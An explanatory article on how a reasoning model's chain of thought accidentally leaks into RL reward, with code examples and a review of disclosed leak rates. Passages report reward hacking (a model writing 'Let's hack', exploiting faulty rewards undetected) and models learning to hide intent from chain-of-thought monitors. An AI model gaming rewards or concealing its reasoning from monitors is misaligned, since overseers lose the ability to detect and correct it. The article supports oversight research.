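# Chain-of-thought leakage into reward during reinforcement learning, and why measured rates are lower bounds

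## What it means for reasoning to leak into reward

Chain-of-thought leakage is an error in training reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. During reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for each attempt. Developers usually intend the reward to depend only on the model's final output, such as an answer, a code patch or a completed spreadsheet. Leakage occurs when the reward calculation accidentally includes the written reasoning too. The model can then earn a higher reward by changing how it writes its reasoning, so the reasoning may no longer accurately show how the model reached its answer.

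This working is usually called the chain of thought, or CoT. Users first obtained it by asking ordinary chat models to "think step by step". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) observes that text obtained this way is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as anything else a chat model writes. Developers of reasoning models instead train the model to produce a chain of thought before its answer. When such a model works as an agent, editing files or clicking through a web page, it alternates between reasoning and acting.

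A chain of thought can be part of the computation that produces an answer. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, networks that produce one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time by passing information through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model outputs it as a token and then reads it back in. Korbak and colleagues therefore describe the chain of thought as working memory, because any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through it. Shorter computations can happen without being written down, so a chain of thought can contain much of what produced an answer and still leave out something important.

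### One step of reinforcement learning

A single round of training runs in the following order, which Yan and Hewitt (2026) formalise in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*.

1. Task. The training system draws a task *x* from a dataset, for instance a maths question or a code repository with failing tests.
2. Reasoning. The model generates a chain of thought *c* in response to *x*. Generation involves chance, so the same task yields different reasoning on each attempt.
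3. Output. The model generates an output *y*, which depends on both *x* and *c*.
4. Score. A grader computes the reward. The intended reward is R(*x*, *y*), a function of the task and the output and nothing else.
5. Update. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the text of high-scoring attempts becomes more probable and the text of low-scoring attempts less probable.

An episode (often called a "trajectory" or "rollout") is one complete attempt at a task, including its reasoning, actions, output and reward. An environment is the task, or family of tasks, together with the code that scores attempts.

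A grader is any component that scores an episode. The simplest is a script that runs the model's code against tests or compares a final answer with a known one. Where no script can judge the output, as with an essay or a slide deck, developers use a language model prompted to give a mark, or a preference model, which is a network trained to predict which of two responses people would choose. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, uses "graders" more narrowly, to mean only the language models that read transcripts and produce scores. The wider sense is more useful for following leakage, because a script can receive reasoning by mistake too.

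The update in step 5 needs a closer look, since it explains how training can shape reasoning that no grader has read. In the method Yan and Hewitt use, a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times, eight in their experiments. Each attempt then gets an advantage, which is its own reward minus the group's average:

A = R − (average R in the group)

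Suppose four of the eight attempts are correct and earn 1, and the other four earn 0. The average is 0.5, so the correct attempts have an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. The algorithm applies that one number to every token in the attempt, the reasoning included. The probability of an attempt shows why it must. Writing π for the probability that the model assigns to a text,

log π(*c*, *y* | *x*) = log π(*c* | *x*) + log π(*y* | *c*, *x*)

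Training pushes the left-hand side up or down in proportion to the advantage, so it also pushes both terms on the right, the first of which is the probability of the reasoning.

A clean reward still shapes the chain of thought, because it reinforces whatever reasoning tends to come before rewarded outputs. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training as, in effect, a search for the chains of thought that are most useful for reaching a high-reward answer. Korbak and colleagues compare reasoning under such training to a network's internal activations, which also receive no direct score and change according to what they contribute to the result. If a muddled, blunt or incriminating line of thought leads to the right answer as often as a polished one, a clean reward does not directly favour the polished one.

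In practice the separation is incomplete. The same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so training a model to make its outputs look good to a preference model may change its reasoning in the same direction. This effect, called spillover, can happen even when no reasoning leaks into the reward. A limit on the length of reasoning can cut out steps that a reader would have wanted to see. If the people who rate outputs have also seen the reasoning, it influences the preference model through their ratings, even though that model never receives the reasoning.

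Keeping reasoning away from graders removes one source of misleading reasoning, but others remain, including a faulty reward for the output. Yan and Hewitt trained models on rewards that contradicted the stated task, such as a reward for exceeding a word limit, and kept the chain of thought out of the reward. The models learned to write up to three times the permitted length while still reasoning about how to stay within it. Across three tasks and three models, a second language model reading the reasoning flagged only 18% of the episodes in which the model exploited the faulty reward.

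### What a leak adds

With leakage, the reward becomes R(*x*, *c*, *y*). The reasoning still affects the reward through the outputs it leads to, but its text can now also raise or lower the reward directly, even when the output stays the same.

Whether the reasoning affects the reward depends on the grader. Exposure means that the grader receives the reasoning *c* as an input. Influence means that changing only the reasoning would change the reward, so that R(*x*, *c*, *y*) differs from R(*x*, *c*′, *y*) for some other reasoning *c*′. If a script receives a whole transcript but uses only the number after the word "Answer", there is exposure without influence. A prompted language model that receives the same transcript has no such built-in filter, and the reasoning may affect its score even if it is instructed to judge only the answer.

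Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a direct test for influence, which is to alter only the reasoning in random episodes and check whether the reward changes by more than its ordinary random variation. The degree of influence can also vary. For example, the reasoning might affect a grader's score only rarely, and then by one point in ten.

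(The similar-sounding "thinking leakage" in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) is a different effect, in which habits from a model's reasoning mode carry over into a mode where it should answer directly.)

Suppose a model attempts the same multiple-choice chemistry question twice and correctly answers C both times. In the first episode, the model writes in its reasoning that it cannot work the problem out and is guessing C because C looks the most plausible. In the second, it chooses C the same way, but its reasoning is a tidy derivation written afterwards to end at C.

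Under the intended reward, both episodes earn 1. If they make up a group of two, the average is 1 and both advantages are zero, so the update favours neither. If a language-model grader also sees the reasoning and gives the guess 0.7 and the derivation 1.0, the average is 0.85 and the advantages are −0.15 and +0.15. Training then makes the admission of a guess less likely and the derivation more likely, without improving the model's chemistry. This can happen even with a well-made grader, since most teachers would also give the derivation a higher mark.

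Three further terms describe what has changed. Reasoning is legible if a reader can follow it easily, whether or not it reflects what produced the answer. Both texts in the example are legible, and the derivation may be the easier one to follow.

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the considerations that actually produced the answer or action. Only the admission of a guess meets that standard. Faithfulness is hard to establish outside invented examples because nobody has a complete account of the model's computation to compare the text with. Researchers instead use indirect tests, which Yan and Hewitt survey. Researchers plant a cue in the question and check whether the reasoning mentions its effect, edit the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, or check whether a reader can use the reasoning to predict what the model will do with an altered question.

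Results from such tests have made developers cautious. In its *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) reports little confidence that any leading model's reasoning text completely and accurately shows how the model reasons. It defends a weaker claim about its own model, which follows from the working-memory argument: if a consideration does not appear legibly in the reasoning text, the model is probably not doing long, step-by-step reasoning about it.

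Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a property of the model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. OpenAI stresses that it depends on the observer as well as the model, since a more capable monitor may extract more from the same text. It also depends on the property. Reasoning can omit most of what happened inside the model and still show clearly that the model is about to delete a failing test. In the chemistry example, the property is whether the model guessed, and an observer judges this correctly from the first text but incorrectly from the second.

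So the update in the example rewards legible text while making the reasoning less faithful and the guessing harder to detect. A developer who measured only legibility would miss the problem. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) includes legibility among its measures but warns against using them as training objectives because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once it becomes a target.

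Leakage creates pressure on the chain of thought, but the direction of that pressure depends on what the grader rewards. For example, a grader that gave higher marks to candid admissions of guessing would push the model towards making them.

### Why developers leave reasoning ungraded

Developers keep reasoning out of the reward mainly because they want to read it for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, argue in a position paper that training rewards outputs for looking acceptable, which gives a model an incentive to keep bad intentions out of them. Reasoning that no one scores carries no such direct incentive, so it can reveal what the outputs would hide. Scoring the reasoning too makes it less revealing, because the model then has an incentive to hide bad intentions there as well.

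Reading a model's chain of thought has helped catch misbehaviour in practice. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, OpenAI (2025) used an ordinary chat model, GPT-4o, to monitor a reasoning model during training on programming tasks. The reasoning model sometimes engaged in reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend, such as making the tests pass without fixing the code. It often stated its plan in its chain of thought, even writing "Let's hack". The monitor caught far more reward hacking when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions. OpenAI also found that a model penalised for such thoughts learned to hide its intent and kept cheating, and therefore recommended against strong direct pressure on reasoning.

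How much a leak could harm monitoring depends on why the reasoning was informative. Korbak and colleagues distinguish necessity, where a task is too hard for the model to do without writing its steps down, from propensity, where the model could do the task silently but tends to think aloud anyway. Redwood Research expects that training against the chain of thought acts mostly on propensity. On that view, a leak would do the least harm to monitoring for long, difficult schemes and the most harm to monitoring that relies on incidental remarks that reveal a guess, a shortcut or a doubtful motive.

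Leaving reasoning ungraded is a choice with drawbacks. Process supervision, the deliberate grading of reasoning steps, can reward valid inferences and discourage unsafe ones. It may also help with tasks whose final result is hard to check, because the steps are much of what can be graded. In OpenAI's experiment, penalising bad thoughts stopped some of the cheating and led the model to complete more tasks honestly. Ungraded reasoning may contain material that a company cannot show its customers, so the company has to pay for a separate model to summarise or clean it. Training on outcomes alone also does not specifically reward the model for keeping its reasoning in readable English.

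Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might reasonably grade the reasoning if doing so made a model much better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor. They warn that an unconditional promise to preserve chains of thought in their present form could prevent useful safety research.

For now, the large developers mostly avoid applying training pressure to models' reasoning. Korbak, Carroll and Baker, writing for OpenAI about how far models can control their reasoning text, refer to the company's "ongoing commitment" not to put optimisation pressure directly on that text. Anthropic reports that, with two exceptions, it does not train against chain-of-thought monitoring.

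A developer who deliberately grades reasoning knows to trust it less afterwards, but one who grades it by accident keeps reading it as if it had never been graded. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that accidental leaks had occurred in the training of models they had released. Anthropic first estimated that about 8% of episodes were affected for one model. OpenAI made its disclosure in the post that Redwood Research reviewed.

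## How reasoning text reaches the grader: evidence from training code and incident reports

Anthropic and OpenAI keep their training code private, so outsiders cannot trace the leaks they disclosed through the code line by line. Open-source reinforcement learning libraries do a similar job, such as TRL, from the AI company Hugging Face, and verl, whose source files carry a ByteDance copyright notice. Their code shows where reasoning and output are passed together as one piece of text, and who has to separate them.

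Suppose a model working as an office agent has to complete a sales spreadsheet. It reasons about the task, opens the file, reads the contents, reasons again, fills in the cells and writes a short closing message. The second time it reasons, it writes that it cannot find the figure for March and will put in a plausible number. The developer wants a grader to judge the finished spreadsheet and the closing message without seeing that reasoning.

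### The default input is the whole response

A language model generates its reasoning and its output as one run of tokens, which the training system converts back into text for scoring. In the training library verl, the naive reward manager converts every token of the response into a single string, without removing the reasoning. It passes that string to the scoring function as `solution_str`, along with the correct answer and some details of the task. This manager was the default in an older version of verl's code.

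TRL does much the same. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a guide to one of the library's training methods, the trainer passes each reward function the prompts and the "completions", the texts the model generated in reply. One of the guide's sample completions contains tagged reasoning followed by an answer. A developer can supply a reward model instead of a function, and it also receives the prompts and completions.

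This is a reasonable default, since the same libraries also train models that have no separate reasoning, and it is often harmless. In another of the guide's examples, the model has to increase a counter, and the reward is the counter's final value. The trainer still passes the completions to the reward function, but the function ignores them, so any reasoning they contain doesn't affect the reward.

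But even a simple script can let the reasoning affect the reward. The guide's example for maths problems compares the first boxed answer in the completion with the correct answer. Putting an answer in a box is a common way to mark it as final. If the completion includes reasoning, the first box may be in that part of the text. The two simplified functions below differ only in the text they search.

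```
# Leaks: searches the reasoning as well as the output
def leaky_reward(response, correct):
    answer = first_boxed_answer(response)
    return 1 if answer == correct else 0

# Does not leak: searches only the output
def clean_reward(response, correct):
    reasoning, marker, output = response.partition(END_OF_REASONING)
    answer = first_boxed_answer(output)
    return 1 if answer == correct else 0
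```

`partition` cuts the response at the first marker that ends a stretch of reasoning. Suppose the correct answer is 12. The model boxes 10 in its reasoning, then notices the mistake and boxes 12 in its output. The leaky function returns 0 and the clean one returns 1. If the model had reasoned the same way but left the 10 unboxed, both would have returned 1. The leaky function therefore discourages the model from boxing provisional answers, which is a fairly trivial effect, but it occurs even though the script only matches text.

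TRL also has an accuracy reward for reasoning models that strips out the reasoning before checking the answer, but the developer has to know to use it.

### Separating reasoning from output

The clean function relies on the marker. If the model runs out of tokens while it is still reasoning, the marker never appears, `partition` returns an empty output and the episode earns 0, which is correct because there is no output to reward. A programmer might just as naturally split the text at the marker and keep the last piece. This gives the same result for a complete response, so the filter would pass any test that used well-formed responses. But if the marker is missing, the last piece is the entire text, and the reasoning would reach the grader.

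Converting tokens to text can also delete the marker. During this conversion, the naive reward manager in verl skips special tokens, which are control symbols that mark the structure of a conversation. If a model marks the limits of its reasoning with special tokens, the conversion removes them but keeps the reasoning, so a scoring function that looks for the marker can't tell which text to remove. Markers written in ordinary text survive the conversion, so whether the same scoring code leaks reasoning can depend on the model.

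A developer can avoid parsing by storing reasoning and output in separate fields from the start. But any code that later rebuilds a transcript from those fields, for a grader or for a log that a grader reads, still has to leave out the reasoning.

Reasoning is harder to separate out when the work takes several turns. The spreadsheet agent reasons twice, with a file operation in between. A chat template, the set of rules for turning a list of messages into one text, determines what happens to the earlier reasoning when a new message arrives. For training with tools, Hugging Face requires a template that leaves earlier messages unchanged when a tool's result is added. TRL automatically substitutes a patched template for some model families, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3. The rule makes sense because training should use the text that the model actually saw, but it also means that any reasoning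 already in the transcript stays there for the rest of the episode.

On this transcript, `clean_reward` cuts at the first marker, which removes the first stretch of reasoning but passes the second, including its note about March, to the grader. Cutting at the last marker would remove both stretches, but also the file operations between them, which the grader may need to see. A correct filter has to go through the transcript turn by turn. Code that was safe for single-answer maths problems can therefore leak reasoning when another team reuses it for an agent.

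Anthropic found its leak in three task areas. Two of them, computer use and office work, tend to involve many turns, but Anthropic has not said that this caused the leak.

### Graders that read the transcript

No script can judge whether an agent has filled in a spreadsheet sensibly, so the developer may use a language model as the grader. The grader's prompt might contain the task, a marking scheme and a record of what the agent did. The easiest way to provide that record is to paste in the full transcript.

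The verl documentation shows how this choice falls to the developer. For a reward model that returns only a score, the library passes along only the last output. For one that writes out a judgement, the developer has to supply a custom reward function, which can put anything in that model's prompt. Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's disclosure also describes how, in some training runs for recent OpenAI models, language-model graders had access to the reasoning of the model being trained.

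How much such a grader responds to the reasoning probably depends on the marking scheme. The grader has little reason to penalise the note about March if the scheme covers only whether the totals are correct, but good reason if it also covers honesty or following instructions, because the agent made up a figure. In that case the leak would make the mark more accurate, since an invented number can look normal in a finished spreadsheet. But the lower reward would discourage the agent from admitting that it invented the number as well as from inventing it.

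Developers normally train a preference model on pairs of responses in the form they expect it to score later. If those responses contained only outputs, and reasoning then reaches the model by accident, the model is scoring text unlike its training data. Its scores may still vary with the reasoning, but it is hard to predict which reasoning would score higher.

A grader's score is often one of several. TRL adds up the results of all the reward functions, with weights if the developer sets them:

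R = *w*₁R₁ + *w*₂R₂ + …

If any term in the reward depends on the reasoning, the total does too. A reward function can also return no score for tasks it does not cover, so a fault in one function may affect only some kinds of task.

A small effect on the score can become a large one in training. By default, TRL divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation, or spread, of the rewards in its group. In the earlier chemistry example, the grader gave 0.7 to the attempt that admitted to guessing and 1.0 to the other. If it had given them 0.97 and 1.0, their advantages would have been a tenth as large before the division but the same after it. So when all the outputs in a group would earn equal marks on their own, training discourages the admission as strongly if the grader deducts 0.03 for it as if it deducts 0.3. Developers can switch this scaling off.

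### Length limits, format checks and time limits

Some reward functions are based on the length of the text, not its content. An example in nano-verl's *Implement Reward Function for Dataset* returns the length of `solution_str` divided by 100, and one in Hugging Face's guide counts tokens. Both only illustrate how to write a reward function. But a real length bonus or penalty computed on the same string would also apply to the reasoning, so a developer who wanted shorter answers could end up with shorter reasoning.

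Format checks can also unintentionally make reward depend on what the reasoning contains. Hugging Face includes an example, inspired by the format reward in the DeepSeek-R1 paper, that returns 1 if the completion consists of tagged reasoning followed by a tagged answer, and 0 otherwise. As written, its search pattern fails if there is a line break in the reasoning, because the dot in a Python search pattern does not match line breaks by default. A model trained on this check would learn to reason in a single paragraph.

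A time limit on scoring can make the reward depend on the reasoning. In verl, developers can set such a limit for each response, because a long, degenerate response can make a text search run almost indefinitely. The limit is off by default. When it is on, an episode earns 0 if scoring takes too long, so a correct answer could earn 0 because a rambling chain of thought slowed down the search.

### Reasoning in the visible output

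Removing the reasoning before scoring would fix all of these faults, but it does not help if the model reasons somewhere else. The spreadsheet agent might put its remark about March in the closing message or in a cell comment. The grader is supposed to read those, so penalizing the remark there is ordinary grading of the output, not a leak.

Redwood Research suspects that, at least for Anthropic's models, training on outputs affects reasoning more than accidentally exposing the reasoning to the grader does. In an appendix to its criticism of the company, it guesses that these models do not distinguish strongly between the thinking field and the output, and sometimes do their thinking in the output. Training on the output would then shape how the model thinks in both places, and Redwood expects this pressure to be significant. A developer could investigate this guess by measuring how often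 reasoning appears in outputs during training.

### Grading reasoning on purpose

Some training code reads the reasoning intentionally. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a ready-made reward that checks whether the reasoning sits between the proper tags, which requires the whole text. Process supervision scores the reasoning steps themselves. Both put pressure on the chain of thought, but neither is leakage, because the developer intends the grader to see it, although the code for an intended check can be identical to the code for an accidental one.

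Developers can also select for certain kinds of reasoning without computing a reward. Before or between stages of reinforcement learning, they often use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example transcripts. Anthropic reports that some of these examples for Claude Mythos Preview came from earlier models and passed through filters that had access to the reasoning. Anthropic lists this separately from the technical error. If a filter drops transcripts because of something in their reasoning, the new model has fewer examples of that reasoning to imitate.

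A model can also inherit pressure on its reasoning by imitating earlier models. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview at an early stage on transcripts from previous models, which had learned in a similar way from still earlier ones. Some models at the start of this chain had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic calls this the main indirect incentive of its kind that it knows of, and fixing every reward function would not remove it.

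Reasoning text can also influence training more slowly, through the developer's decisions. Anthropic does not use its monitors to compute rewards, but it sometimes changes training because of what they find. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, objects that using monitoring results for anything except a last-resort alarm will favour models that hide their intentions. Anthropic's April account describes a precaution against this. When monitoring reveals a problem, staff build a separate test that reproduces it, then write training data that resembles neither the test nor the monitored cases. This makes training depend less directly on the monitor, but what the monitor catches still determines which problems get fixed.

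### What developers have said about causes

In its April 2026 account of Mythos Preview, Anthropic attributes the leak to a technical error that gave reward code in some environments access to chains of thought. In some cases that code included preference models. The error affected only computer use through a graphical interface, office-related tasks and a small set of STEM environments. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research points out that Opus 4.6 had already had a separate, much smaller exposure, concentrated near the end of its training.

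The mention of preference models is the most informative detail because it shows that not every affected environment relied on a script to check a file or a number. With scripts alone, the reasoning text might have reached the grader without influencing the reward. That is much less likely with a preference model. Anthropic concludes that the error would have applied some supervision to the chains of thought, but does not know whether it significantly affected the model's reasoning.

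The exposure in an older model, Claude Opus 4, had a different cause. In a pilot report on the model's sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) acknowledges that training applied some pressure that probably discouraged Opus 4 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. The company had no strict policy against such pressure at the time, and it had internal miscommunications about it that came to light only when METR, an outside organisation reviewing the report, asked questions. Anthropic says it moved away from the practice in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Better code would not have been enough to prevent the exposure in Opus 4, because staff did not share a clear understanding of whether they should keep reasoning away from training pressure.

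Redwood Research offers an organisational explanation for the later errors but calls it wild speculation. Many groups may have been building environments in parallel, and each could have made the same mistake, while nobody was directly responsible for checking that every environment kept reasoning away from the reward. Redwood adds that miscommunication about the goal may have persisted.

The public code makes this explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it. If a training system passes on the whole response by default, whoever writes a new environment must remember to remove the reasoning, and forgetting to do so affects every episode in that environment. Anthropic did review environments before training for opportunities to earn rewards by cheating and for mismatches between the prompt and the reward. An environment can pass both checks and still leak, because the grader can receive the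 reasoning even when the task is clearly stated and the reward is well chosen.

A fault in shared code could also produce this pattern if only those three areas used that code. Separate mistakes by many teams would suggest putting someone in charge of checking every environment, while a shared fault might need only one repair.

Anthropic has not published enough to decide between them. Its April account does not describe the faulty code or identify which of the three areas used preference models. The passage on the error ends with a note that text was redacted to protect intellectual property. Anthropic's technical staff can read the full text, and the company planned to show it to some external reviewers. It shared further details about Opus 4 with METR but left them out of the published report.

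## What developers have disclosed about their own training runs

Anthropic and OpenAI have both searched their own training runs for leaked reasoning and published some of what they found. The two companies count different things, and Anthropic has published different figures at different times for two of its models.

Anthropic has made disclosures in at least four documents. Its *2025 pilot risk report* covered Claude Opus 4. Its *System Card* (a developer's description of a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards) for Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Anthropic then published the *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview in April and a general Risk Report in August. OpenAI made its disclosure in a blog post in May.

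The table lists the figures in the order developers disclosed them. The August rows are based on the passage Zvi quotes from section 5.2.3 of the Risk Report, and the OpenAI rows are based on Redwood Research's review of the blog post.

| Model | Disclosed | Rate | What the rate counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | no rate | – | Anthropic, pilot risk report |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | below 0.01% | samples exposed by one error, mostly near the end of training | Anthropic, system card, as recounted by Redwood Research |
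| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 8% | reinforcement learning episodes affected by an error that let reward code see the reasoning | Anthropic, risk update |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026 | no rate | the same error | Anthropic, risk update |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | May 2026 | 1.5% | episodes scored by an affected grader, possibly within only part of training | OpenAI, as reported by Redwood Research |
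| GPT-5.4 Instant | May 2026 | no rate | – | OpenAI, as reported by Redwood Research |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2026 | 0.2% | episodes with leakage "that were trained on" | Anthropic's Risk Report, as quoted by Zvi |
| Claude Mythos Preview | August 2026 | 5.1% | same | same |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | August 2026 | 1.4% | same | same |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | August 2026 | 0.27% | same | same |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | August 2026 | 2.7% | same | same |

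### Anthropic's disclosures up to April 2026

The Opus 4 row has no rate because the pilot report, which looked back at risk in early summer 2025, disclosed a practice but gave no count of episodes. Opus 4 is also a borderline case because leakage is by definition unintended, and Anthropic had not firmly decided what it intended.

According to Redwood Research's history of Anthropic's incidents, Anthropic disclosed in February that a technical error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to the reward in fewer than 0.01% of samples. Redwood argues that after noticing this error, Anthropic should have reworked its development process to prevent it from happening again.

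A second, larger error had already affected the same model. Anthropic disclosed it on 7 April in the risk update for Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to a limited group of customers. The error affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The February figure therefore covered only one fault, not the model's total exposure, and readers could not have known this from the figure alone.

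The 8% is an average over all of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning, but the leaks occurred in only three task areas, so the rate within those areas must have been higher. If those areas supplied a fifth of all episodes, for example, 40% of their episodes leaked. Anthropic's public account does not include their actual share. The 8% also excludes the filtered transcripts used for supervised fine-tuning, because those are not reinforcement learning episodes.

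Anthropic treated the leak as one of several errors. One of the four core findings at the front of the April document is that the company had identified errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic did not believe these errors posed significant safety risks at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but it described the standard of rigour behind them as insufficient for more capable future models.

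Redwood took the repeated exposure as evidence that Anthropic's processes were inadequate, and estimated that a few hours of work should have been enough to notice the larger error while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were in training. But because Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on reading the chain of thought, Redwood did not regard the incidents as representative of how carefully the company does its safety work. It thought Anthropic took more care over the parts that mattered more to the safety case.

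### OpenAI's disclosure in May 2026

In the same post, Redwood applauded OpenAI for seemingly keeping reasoning out of training, which Anthropic had failed to do. Its evidence was indirect. OpenAI's models seemed to describe an intent to misbehave quite readily, as in published excerpts from the reasoning model o3, and Redwood had heard that some OpenAI staff were putting a lot of effort into the problem.

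OpenAI then found leaks in its own past training runs by scanning them with a system it had built to automatically detect training on the chain of thought. According to Redwood Research's review, 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking went to a grader that could read the reasoning. The problem also affected GPT-5.4 Instant, but the review doesn't include a rate for that model.

It is unclear what the 1.5% is a percentage of. Redwood notes in a footnote that OpenAI's post refers to a "portion of training which had CoT grading", without making clear how much of the model's reinforcement learning that portion covers. If it covers only a tenth, for example, then 0.15% of all episodes went to the affected grader. To be conservative, Redwood assumes that the 1.5% applies to all of the reinforcement learning, which is sensible for judging risk but may overstate the share of training affected by the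 leak that OpenAI found.

OpenAI staff sent Redwood an early draft of this disclosure. Redwood at first struggled to evaluate key claims because crucial information was missing. OpenAI then answered the questions Redwood considered most important in the post and revised it to address Redwood's main criticisms. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, to compare how easily the model could be monitored.

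OpenAI's post left out some information, and how much this matters depends on how far a reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood found the post very reasonable if the missing information would probably support OpenAI, but unconvincing if OpenAI had chosen what to report in order to reassure people. That doubt applies mostly to OpenAI's conclusion that the leak did little damage. The admission that a leak occurred is easier to accept, since a company trying to look good would have little reason to invent one.

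### Anthropic's August figures

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed leaks in multiple training runs, raising the number of models reported to be affected from three recent ones to seven. Zvi quotes rates for six models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one rate, presumably because both came from the same training, which the report elsewhere describes as producing a single final model.

In April, Anthropic wrote that the error would have applied some supervision to Mythos Preview's reasoning. In August it also used stronger wording, describing the exposed reasoning as "influencing the training signal". Anthropic was therefore claiming influence as well as exposure, although the percentages do not separate the two.

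The rates do not fall steadily from one version to the next. The rate rises from 0.2% for Opus 4.6 to 1.4% for Opus 4.7, then drops to 0.27% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 then have ten times the rate of Opus 4.8. Without the dates of the training runs, the published rates don't show whether Anthropic fixed the problem after April and then let it back in, because a model released after a fix may have done much of its training before it.

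Anthropic acknowledged that it had believed almost all the sources of leakage were gone, then found more on further analysis. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), a news report from the day of publication, Anthropic describes the 2.7% figure for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a lower bound and aims to bring leakage below 0.1% with new controls.

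None of the August rates meets that 0.1% target. Opus 4.6 comes closest at 0.2%, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have needed a 27-fold reduction. The small error disclosed in February would have met the target, at less than a tenth of the permitted rate. But a company can count only the leaks it has found, so a measured rate below 0.1% would be reassuring only if its search was thorough.

Zvi read the August passage as showing that the problem was worse than people had thought, and doubted that Anthropic had fully fixed it, since the company kept finding new instances. The longer list of models supports him, but the figure for Mythos Preview, the only model with a published rate for the larger error in April, went down. He also considered the report as a whole a moderately positive sign, because he had expected mistakes at least this bad but had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all.

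The report described the leaks in a chapter on failures of safety processes, alongside several unrelated failures. In one, Anthropic trained an early version of the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to engage in bad behaviour that it was only supposed to report. In another, filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data were misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing. The report also revised a risk rating. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic now rates a risk from its models in February as low, though it had called that risk very low at the time.

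### Why Mythos Preview's rate fell from 8% to 5.1%

The April and August figures for Mythos Preview may both be correct, because Anthropic described them differently. In April it counted episodes affected by an error that "allowed reward code to see chains-of-thought", and in August it counted episodes with leakage "that were trained on". Anthropic does not explain the lower August figure in the passage Zvi quotes, so any link between that figure and the new wording is an inference.

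The inference is plausible because a model can generate an episode without being trained on it. In the group-based method described earlier, for instance, a group of attempts with equal rewards contributes nothing to the reward-based update, and a developer may drop it. Episodes can also crash or run out of time. A developer may also discard a whole stretch of training, as Anthropic did when it restarted the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from a point before the faulty data. Leaked episodes in a discarded stretch would not have shaped the final model.

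Suppose Mythos Preview generated 1,000 episodes, of which 80 leaked. If Anthropic counted only the leaked episodes it trained on, but still divided by 1,000, a rate of 5.1% would mean that it trained on 51 of the 80 and left out 29, which would be an ordinary share to discard.

If Anthropic divided by the number of episodes it trained on, discarding episodes can explain a lower rate only if leaked episodes were discarded more often than clean ones. Suppose Anthropic trained on 80% of the 920 clean episodes, which is 736. To get a rate of about 5%, it would have had to train on only about 40 of the 80 leaked episodes, or half. This is possible, since computer use and office work involve long episodes with many chances to fail, but Anthropic has not published how many episodes it discarded in any area.

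A change in what counts as leakage could also have lowered the figure. The April wording covers reward code that could access the reasoning, and further checks might have shown that in some environments the code never received it. Or the first estimate, which Anthropic gave only as an approximation, may have been too high.

If any of the additional leaks that Anthropic discovered had affected Mythos Preview, they would have raised its estimated rate. The fall in the estimate shows only that whatever lowered it outweighed anything that raised it. It isn't evidence that Anthropic's search found no more leaks in that model's training.

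For most purposes 5.1% is the better figure, because it is more recent and counts episodes that contributed to the model's training. The 8% figure is still useful as a record of how often the error occurred, if the first estimate was sound. The difference between the two doesn't measure progress, because both describe the same finished model.

### The conflicting figures for Opus 4.6

Opus 4.6 has three different published rates of chain-of-thought leakage into reward. The February system card put the rate below 0.01%. In May, Redwood's review of OpenAI's post gave 8% each for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In August, Anthropic gave a figure of 0.2%.

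The 8% appears to be a mistake by Redwood. Anthropic's April text gives that rate for Mythos Preview and says the same error affected the other two models, but it gives no rate for either. Redwood's earlier history of the incidents makes the same distinction. The August figures make a rate near 8% very unlikely for Opus 4.6. Its estimate would have had to fall by a factor of 40 while Mythos Preview's fell by a factor of about 1.6, and a change in counting applied the same way to both models would not produce that difference.

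One error could still have produced such different rates in the two models. Opus 4.6 may have trained on fewer computer and office tasks, or the faulty code may have entered its training late. Anthropic's April account does not settle this. The August passage that Zvi quotes gives no rate for Sonnet 4.6, so assigning it 8%, 0.2% or anything in between would be a guess.

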